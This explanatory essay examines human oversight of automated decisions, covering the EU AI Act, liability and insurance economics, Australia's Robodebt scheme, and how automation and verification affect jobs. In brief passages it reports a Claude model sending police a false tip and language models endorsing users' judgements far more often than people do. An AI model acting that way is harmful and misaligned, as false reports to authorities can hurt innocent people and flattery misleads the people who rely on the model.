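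Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. At least two competent people must separately verify the match. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. For other systems, oversight measures must suit the risk, so supervision with the power to intervene can be enough.

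None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that companies need in order to comply were late. In summer 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the postponement as perhaps the law's most important change. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

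### Decisions that a human should make regardless

The demand for a human decision is the only one of the four that better software can't meet. Its supporters argue that someone facing prison should be judged by a person who can understand what prison means. They also argue that a judge can show mercy in a case the rules didn't foresee, and that when a state uses force against someone, an official should take responsibility for it. Another complaint is that automated systems such as credit scoring rate people by how others like them behaved. Loan officers do this too, but an applicant can at least try to persuade them that this case is different.

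Pope Leo XIV applied this kind of principle to a narrow set of decisions when he addressed AI scientists on October 30, 2026. According to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026), he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His list leaves out invoices and most other office work. Even for the decisions he listed, "oversight" could mean less than having a person decide each case.

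Insisting on human decisions can do harm if the machine is better. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm, instead of judges, choose which defendants to jail before trial could cut the jail population by 42 percent with no increase in crime. The estimate involves some guesswork, because nobody knows how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. But if the true reduction is even half that large, a right to a human decision would keep many people in jail unnecessarily, and most of them would probably prefer the algorithm.

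The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) makes a related objection in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, so Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This answers people who want a human because they expect a fairer result, but not those who think only a person should have the authority to imprison someone. Evidence about accuracy can't settle that disagreement, though it can show any accuracy lost by requiring a human decision.

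A reviewer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it doesn't satisfy the principle either. If the point is that a person should consider the defendant's case, somebody has to read the file and be willing to reach a different answer. A genuine human decision therefore takes more work than most oversight rules imply, which is one reason to reserve it for a short list of decisions like the Pope's.

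Some philosophers call for human control that does not require a person to oversee every case. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took the term "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

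A lending system meets the tracking condition if it refuses people because they probably can't repay, and changes its answer when someone corrects their income. It fails that condition if it refuses them because of where they live. German law forbids scores that use only address data. The system meets the tracing condition if, say, a credit manager knows where the model is unreliable and accepts responsibility for using it. Neither condition requires a person to look at each application, and a clerk who clicks "approve" on all of them without understanding the model helps meet neither.

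This describes what people want from human control better than a rule about reviewers does, but it is hard to apply to general AI models. Nobody at Anthropic expected a Claude model to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. If even a model's developer can't predict such behaviour, it is unclear who understands the model well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Restricting what an agent can do makes the condition easier to meet, because a manager can understand a list of permitted actions much better than they can understand a model.

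### Reviewers who take the blame

A rule that requires a human reviewer can also make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compares the way the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it to the way a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

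The aftermath of the 2018 crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide the next year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed and supervised the job and supplied the faulty software.

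*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that they mostly rely on people to do things that experiments show they do badly. Worse, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would otherwise have to show that its algorithm is accurate and fair can reply that an official makes the final decision. The vendor can give the same answer, much as SCHUFA did when it said that lenders made the decisions.

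Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case. This proposal fits the experimental evidence, which suggests that the effect of human review varies greatly between tasks. The process takes longer than adding an approval button, and it works only if someone outside the agency can reject a bad justification.

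Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to compensate for a machine's weaknesses without checking whether the two work well together. They point out that the person might be there to correct errors, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, take liability, slow the process down, or just keep a job. These roles need different arrangements. Someone who catches errors needs time and independent information, while someone who hears complaints needs the authority to reverse a decision. A law that only requires "a human in the loop" lets the company choose the role, and it will probably choose the cheapest one.

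McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the AI Act has a similar gap, since nobody specifies who the overseer is. McClune says the job often goes to senior employees whom companies laid off and then rehired as contractors. This is an opinion piece with no figures on how common this is, but a contractor on a short engagement is badly placed to stop a system the client has just paid for.

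Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that oversight rules often fail to prevent harm or make responsibility clear, and attributes this to the focus on one person and one machine. Professionals learn to judge difficult cases partly by consulting each other. Banks worries that they will consult each other less when an AI gives them a confident answer, and cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did. As a remedy, Banks proposes more contact between the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects, which is plausible but not tested in the paper.

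These criticisms challenge the assumption that naming a reviewer makes someone accountable. They don't show that human involvement is useless. Whoever is blamed for a harm should have had the power to prevent it, and in most organisations that person is the manager who chose the system and set the reviewer's workload.

### Liability and insurance

Economists would start by making the right organisation liable. If a firm is liable for the harm its system does, it has a reason to take care, and the government doesn't have to tell it how. In the version of the invoice example where customers bear most of the loss, making the firm liable for all of it lowers the break-even error rate from 9.5 percent to 0.73 percent. The firm can then choose a reviewer, a limit on payments or better software, or pay the occasional claim if none of these is worth the cost.

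Dividing liability between the software's maker and its operator is harder. Suppose each pays half. An uncaught error now costs the operator only $1,000, and the error rate at which review breaks even for the operator rises to 1.5 percent. If 1 percent of invoices are wrong, the operator drops a reviewer who is worth keeping. But the maker now has more reason to improve the software. With a million invoices a year, halving the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent would prevent 5,000 errors and save the maker up to $5 million in claims.

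Obidzinski and Oytana study this trade-off in a model where a maker chooses an AI's accuracy and price, a user chooses how much effort to put into judging the case, and a third party suffers any harm. If the user knows how accurate the AI is, it is best to make the user pay for all of the harm. The maker still has a reason to improve the AI, because a user who pays for its errors will pay more for a more accurate one.

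That changes if the user overrates the AI. Suppose the operator in the invoice example thinks the error rate is 0.1 percent when it is 1 percent. The operator expects a $10 review to save only $1.37, so it drops the reviewer, although the review would save $13.65. Making the operator fully liable doesn't help, because the operator doesn't expect to pay. The maker can also exploit the mistake, since it has less reason to offer the right level of accuracy to customers who misjudge how accurate the AI is.

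In the model, shifting some liability to the maker usually brings the AI's accuracy closer to the best level. Under certain conditions it also makes the user more careful, but it can also make them less careful. A court can't simply penalise careless users, because it can't observe how hard someone thought before accepting an answer. The model doesn't establish how large the maker's share should be in any real market, but it gives a reason to share liability wherever automation bias is common.

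The EU revised its product liability rules in October 2024 to cover software, so people can claim against a maker for injury or damaged property. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in February 2025.

Insurance spreads the losses that remain. A small builder might send 200 invoices a year through a system that misdirects $1 million once in 10,000 invoices. The builder then has about a 2 percent chance each year of a loss that would probably end the business. An insurer with 1,000 such clients can expect about 20 claims a year, so it would have to charge each client a little over $20,000 a year. If the builder blocked payments above $10,000 until someone approved them, the expected loss would fall to $200 a year at most, and the premium could fall too.

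The insurer therefore has a reason to find out which precautions work, and it can reward them without checking the builder's invoices. Motor insurers do much the same when they base drivers' premiums on their claims. But if the premium doesn't depend on precautions, insurance makes matters worse, because the builder no longer has a reason to pay for them.

Insurers also need losses to be reasonably independent and measurable. If all 1,000 builders use the same model and a faulty update affects them all, the insurer faces up to $1 billion in claims at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

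### What liability cannot cover

Liability does little to deter a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a startup with $5 million runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the startup can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $5,000. A $20,000 safeguard that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50,000 but the startup's expected loss by only $2,500, so the startup won't buy it. Governments can require such companies to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. They can also hold the agent's maker liable for whatever the operator can't pay. Obidzinski and Oytana cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that this may be the best rule when users are insolvent.

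Liability also works less well when losses are small and spread over many people. Few people will sue over $50, and many will never learn that software overcharged them. If only one victim in ten makes a claim, a firm that is legally liable for all the harm pays for a tenth of it, and the break-even rate in the invoice example returns to 9.5 percent. Class actions, in which many people sue together, help if someone discovers the pattern. A regulator with the power to audit the system can look for the pattern without waiting for a victim to discover it.

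Money also can't undo a death or return years spent in prison. Liability for damages may still make a company more careful, but any sum used in the break-even rule understates the reason to check for such harms beforehand. Whether a human should do the check still depends on whether a human would catch the error.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an automated system is wrong and the organisation using it doesn't want to find out. Australians on welfare benefits report their income every two weeks, and their benefits fall as their income rises. The government had long compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office to find people who might have been overpaid.

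A discrepancy didn't prove that anyone owed money. Officials used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, obtained payslips or asked the employer what it had paid and when.

Robodebt automated most of this work. A computer sent letters asking people to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. By late 2016 the government was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week.

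Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The system would spread his $26,000 evenly over the year, count $1,000 as income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had truthfully reported none, and demand some of his benefits back.

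The software did the arithmetic correctly, but the rule it applied had no basis in law. A person applying that rule to each case would have made the same mistake, as staff did in many of the scheme's early cases, which they processed themselves using averages. The old search for payslips was the check that mattered, because it brought in facts that the tax office's figure didn't contain.

The people who received the letters found the errors first. By early 2017 many had complained to journalists and politicians, and volunteers were collecting their stories on a website called Not My Debt. The ombudsman investigated and recommended clearer letters and better support, but left the legal basis of averaging largely unchallenged.

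Appeals worked better. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that a person's average income couldn't prove a debt. The government did not contest these rulings in a higher forum, where a decision would have been public and harder to ignore. It dealt with the individual debts and kept sending letters to other people. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan was inconsistent with the legislation.

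The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case that a legal aid body brought for Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averages alone and later promised refunds. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

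That is roughly A$2,000 each, too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. A class action eventually added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The government was easy to identify and able to pay, yet the prospect of liability didn't deter it, perhaps because taxpayers would bear the cost rather than the officials in charge. Compensation also couldn't undo all the harm. Two mothers told the royal commission that investigated the scheme about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

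The people who heard Robodebt appeals reached the right answer, but nobody had to apply their rulings to the hundreds of thousands of people who hadn't appealed. If the law had required the government either to contest each adverse ruling in public or to correct every similar debt, the government would have had to defend income averaging in 2017.

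## How much human work remains

A bank that decides 100,000 loan applications a year may need only one full-time employee to hear appeals, even though that employee can matter a great deal to the applicants. The value of a human check is therefore weak evidence that jobs are safe, just as a particular task that needs no human is weak evidence that human labour is unnecessary. Both conclusions depend on how many hours of work remain and what those hours pay.

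### The hours left after automation

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month and each takes a person 30 minutes. That is 500 hours of work, or about three full-time jobs. If AI takes over all the cases, people might review only the 139 where its confidence is lowest, the same share as in the predicted best mix for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 10 minutes each, the reviews take about 23 hours, or three days a month for one person. Each review may be worth its cost, but the office would need nearly 22 times as many cases to provide 500 hours of human work.

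The result depends on how many cases people see and how long they spend on each.

| What people do | Hours per 1,000 cases | Growth in volume that restores 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case for 10 minutes | 167 | 3-fold |
| Decide 139 hard cases, at an hour each | 139 | 3.6-fold |
| Decide 139 cases, at 30 minutes each | 70 | 7-fold |
| Review 139 cases for 10 minutes | 23 | 22-fold |
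| Audit 10 cases for 10 minutes | 1.7 | 300-fold |

The cases that AI passes to a person may take longer than 10 minutes each, since they are probably harder than average and the person may have to decide them from scratch. Auditing 410 cases to establish the error rate, as in the invoice example, would take another 68 hours at 10 minutes each, almost three times as long as a month of reviews. The office would have to repeat the audit whenever the provider replaced the model.

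Lower costs should also bring in more cases, but 22-fold growth is a lot to expect. If human time was half the cost of a case and the AI costs almost nothing, the cost per case falls by slightly less than half. The office would need to sell 22 times as much at about half the price. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests only tripled. Demand kept the number of telephone operators rising for decades, but dial exchanges in smaller cities had removed only about half of the operators' work, so calls only had to double to make up for it.

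### Comparative advantage and pay

The people who lose those 477 hours can look for other work, including work that machines do well. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out for trade between countries in 1817. Suppose a firm's computers can produce either 100 contracts or 200 invoices an hour, while an employee can produce one contract or ten invoices. The computers are better at both. But an hour the employee spends on invoices saves the computers three minutes, enough to produce five contracts. An hour spent on a contract saves them only 36 seconds, enough for two invoices. As long as computing is scarce, the firm gains by having the employee prepare invoices.

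In the same example, the employee's work may pay very little. An hour of it saves three minutes of computing, so the firm will pay no more than those three minutes cost, which is $30 if computing costs $600 per hour. If the price of computing falls to $60 per hour, the limit falls to $3, which may be less than the minimum wage or the cost of supervising the employee. Comparative advantage means the employee can still do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

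Restrepo extends this reasoning to a whole economy in which computing can do every kind of work. A worker's pay settles at A × CEU. A is what a unit of computing adds to output, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing needed to replicate the most demanding work that person can do. If engineers halve the computing needed for every task, A doubles and CEU halves, so pay stays the same. If they halve it only for one group's tasks, A barely changes and that group's pay falls by about half.

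Some tasks may stay with people in this economy. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which does not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because if only people did one part of it, their fixed hours would hold back everything else. Supplementary work can remain entirely human, but it doesn't pay more than A × CEU either, because employers would automate it if it did.

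The model's most hopeful result is that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there, the economy outside would be using their labour inefficiently, which competitive markets rule out. But this protects only total wages, and if better algorithms set the pace of automation, a group's pay drops suddenly once AI can do the last task its workers could move to. Restrepo also acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone must compete with data centres for scarce resources such as land and energy. Income from everything except computing would still rise then, but more of it could go to landowners than to workers.

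In the limit Restrepo describes, labour's share of income falls to zero because computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, replacing eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the world's present computing capacity. On those figures the limit is a long way off, although AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

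### When automating some tasks raises the value of the rest

Until AI can do everything, automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin an otherwise excellent product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

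Suppose a consultant's report is worth $1,000 if all five of its tasks are perfect, and the consultant does each at 80 percent quality. The report is worth $1,000 × 0.8⁵, or $328. AI then takes over four of the tasks at 95 percent quality. The consultant now has five times as long for the fifth and also reaches 95 percent, so the report is worth $774. The same improvement by the consultant also adds more value when AI does the other tasks. Raising the fifth task from 80 to 90 percent would have added $41 when the consultant did everything, but it adds $81 with AI doing the other four.

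Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation. They also argue that when the tasks in a job depend on each other, the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate how many people it will displace. Automating one task changes what a firm gains from automating the next, so the firm may do best to automate several at once, even if automating any one alone wouldn't be profitable.

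The effect ends when a machine can do the last task too. While only the consultant can do that task, the $774 report can't be produced without the consultant. Once AI can do it at 90 percent quality, AI alone can produce a report worth $733, and the consultant adds $41. At 95 percent, the consultant adds nothing to the report's value, and the consultant's pay depends only on the cost of the computing saved. A worker whose pay has risen through years of partial automation could therefore lose most of it when the last task is automated.

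The effect on pay can also end earlier. If many people can do the last task, competition among them keeps pay low even though the task is valuable. And if each consultant finishes five reports in the time one used to take, but clients want only twice as many, firms need fewer consultants. The final check in an automated process can support good jobs only if it is hard for both machines and most people, and firms need a lot of it.

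### Radiologists since 2016

Radiology has been the best-known test of the sweeping conclusion since 2016, when Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists and predicted that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400 people. Hinton told the newspaper that his remarks had been too broad, and wrong about the timing but not the direction. Later that year, Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, or roughly 9 percent more after inflation.

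The way radiologists divide their time helps to explain this. In a study Mousa cites, they spent 36 percent of it interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and teaching. If AI cut all image reading by 44 percent, the reduction found in the MASAI breast-screening trial, it would remove about 16 percent of a radiologist's work, and a 19 percent increase in patients would bring the workload back to its original level. Even if AI did all the reading, a 56 percent increase would be enough to do this. Demand for scans can plausibly grow that much, whereas the office in the first example needed 22 times as many cases.

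This shows that automating a job's best-known task can leave most of the job intact, and that young doctors who followed Hinton's advice would have missed out on a well-paid career. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because most of the AI tools radiologists used in this period looked for a single condition on one type of scan. The calculation also depends on the other 64 percent of the work staying with people, and a general model that can explain a scan to a patient might take over some of that too.

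### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues disagree with Restrepo about what stays scarce. Restrepo's AI systems need no guidance, so the supply of computing is what limits the economy. Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking limits it instead, because computing grows much faster than people's capacity to verify what it produces. Their model gives each task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is

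c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's pay, t is the time until anyone can tell whether the output was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. The investor's checker is expensive even if the review itself is short, because that person stays responsible for the outcome the whole time. More experience makes checking cheaper only if experts' pay rises more slowly than their experience does.

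Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are affordable to verify. A task is cheap to automate if a machine costs less than a worker, and affordable to verify if checking it costs no more than the firm is willing to spend on safety.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: machines do the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: machines do the work and nobody checks it properly |
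| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can judge | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that others can hardly judge |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. In the Safe Industrial Zone, people still do some checking, which may take 23 hours where the work once took 500. In the Runaway Risk Zone, people may do no work, even though the output still needs checking.

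Firms may choose to use AI unchecked because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose AI saves a firm $30 per case compared with an employee, but in one case in 1,000 it makes a mistake that an employee wouldn't, causing $100,000 of damage, of which the firm pays a tenth. The firm's expected loss is $10 per case, so it still gains $20. If an expert check costs $40, checked AI would cost the firm $10 more per case than an employee, even if the expert caught every error. The firm therefore uses AI unchecked, although the expected damage of $100 per case is more than three times the saving. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, its cheapest option would be to leave the work to employees. Liability rules therefore affect how many people have work.

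Catalini and colleagues expect firms to have experts check only samples and the riskiest cases. They also expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few companies rich enough to guarantee the results of AI work. On this view, checking becomes more valuable but provides few jobs.

All of this is theory, and Catalini and colleagues haven't measured how many tasks fall into each zone or how quickly tasks move between them. The zone boundaries also don't depend on the AI's error rate, which enters the model separately, so a nearly perfect system and an error-prone one can fall in the same zone. Restrepo could reply that checking is another task that AI will eventually do too. Catalini and colleagues answer that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks, as today's models often do.

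### Where future checkers come from

People learn to check work largely by doing it. A junior accountant who has prepared hundreds of invoices knows what a wrong one looks like. If AI prepares them all, the firm saves the junior's wages now and may lack an experienced reviewer in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. In the simple version of their model, experience S changes each year by

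T_m + T_sim − d × S

where T_m is time spent doing the work, T_sim is time spent practising on simulated cases, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. In the long run S settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d. If automation removes 80 percent of the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by 80 percent and each check costs five times as much. With d at 10 percent a year, experience would be about 40 percent lower after seven years and checking about two-thirds more expensive. A firm could automate its junior work and not notice the damage for years.

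Senior experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections to an AI's drafts can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, since a competitor can sell the same knowledge.

The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is simulated practice. AI could give a trainee a thousand difficult invoices in a few weeks, including types of fraud that an ordinary junior might meet once in a career. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes this as a way to compress years of experience into months. But Catalini and colleagues concede that if people can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn to do it, so practice is hardest to arrange for the work that will need human checkers longest. A firm that pays for the practice may also lose its trainees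 to a rival that doesn't.

The model may overestimate how many juniors a profession needs. An office that once employed three people and now needs 23 hours of review a month can manage with fewer successors. It matters more that the few it trains get enough practice to recognise errors.

People who oversee automated work may not need decades of experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, in which people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Sessions by people who seemed to be novices at the task met the strictest standard of success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for intermediate to expert users. Most of the benefit of expertise therefore came from basic competence. But Claude rated both the users' expertise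 and the outcomes, and a session could count as a success even if the user had missed an error. Experts might have a larger advantage in spotting subtle mistakes than in getting a program to work.

Employers appear to be hiring fewer beginners. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where people mainly used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out that the company tripled in size in a year and that its number of technical jobs grew. If its technical staff also tripled, it would have twice as many juniors as before.

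In an internal April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Nobody has measured such a shortage yet, and it would take years to appear.

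### Managing agents as a job

Automation also creates new work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees turning to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, writing instructions for groups of them, and having one agent review another's output. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent. The share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 percent. One product design team handed the writing of short website texts to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude instead.

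The rise from 10 to 22 percent is in the share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how many hours people spend on oversight. Some meta-work is also meant to reduce the need for human attention. For example, one employee might spend a day building an agent that sorts requests from all the other employees.

Agents produce too much output for people to read thoroughly. By August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hochstein gives the report's estimates of how many hours a person would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading could get through about 9 percent of that output. Engineers must therefore be relying on tests, summaries and samples, whatever the company's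 policy on oversight.

Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a human. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and in Gans and Goldfarb's model, labour becomes more valuable at a bottleneck. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presents human attention as either a bottleneck that slows productivity or a force multiplier that keeps people employed, but it could be both. A waiting agent also costs much less than a waiting employee. Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

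Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the AI, gives its staff generous access to it, and is growing fast enough to find new work for most people whose tasks disappear. Evidence from ordinary offices is weaker. *Botsitting*, by rawveg, describes a survey of 6,000 office workers published by Glean, which sells workplace AI. The respondents said AI saved them 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours giving it context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. People are poor at estimating such hours from memory. But if the figures are even roughly right, a good deal of oversight doesn't appear in anyone's job description, and the net saving is much smaller than 11 hours.

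### Employment in the wider economy

If AI were already making human labour unnecessary, unemployment should be rising fastest in the occupations that use it most. According to TechInformed, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in those occupations since the release of ChatGPT, though they found tentative signs of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25. In July 2026, McCrory again found no such rise in unemployment using newer data. Fortune (2026) reports that he attributes this to Claude not handling all the tasks of any job in the US government's occupational catalogue, and to complex work still needing people to direct AI and catch its errors.

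Unemployment figures can miss a fall in hiring. US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never finds a first job in accounting doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. This seems to matter, because in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

A fall in office hiring doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Heavy hiring during the pandemic, the sharp rise in interest rates from 2022, and the move of some work abroad were holding back hiring in the same years. Companies also cut hiring before laying anyone off in many ordinary slowdowns, so that pattern isn't specific to AI.

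A better test would compare similar companies that faced the same interest rates and had hired equally heavily, but adopted AI at different times. To show whether oversight is still needed, it would also have to record how much of the AI's work people still review. A company that hires fewer people because AI output needs no review looks the same in employment statistics as one where a few reviewers each check the work of many agents.
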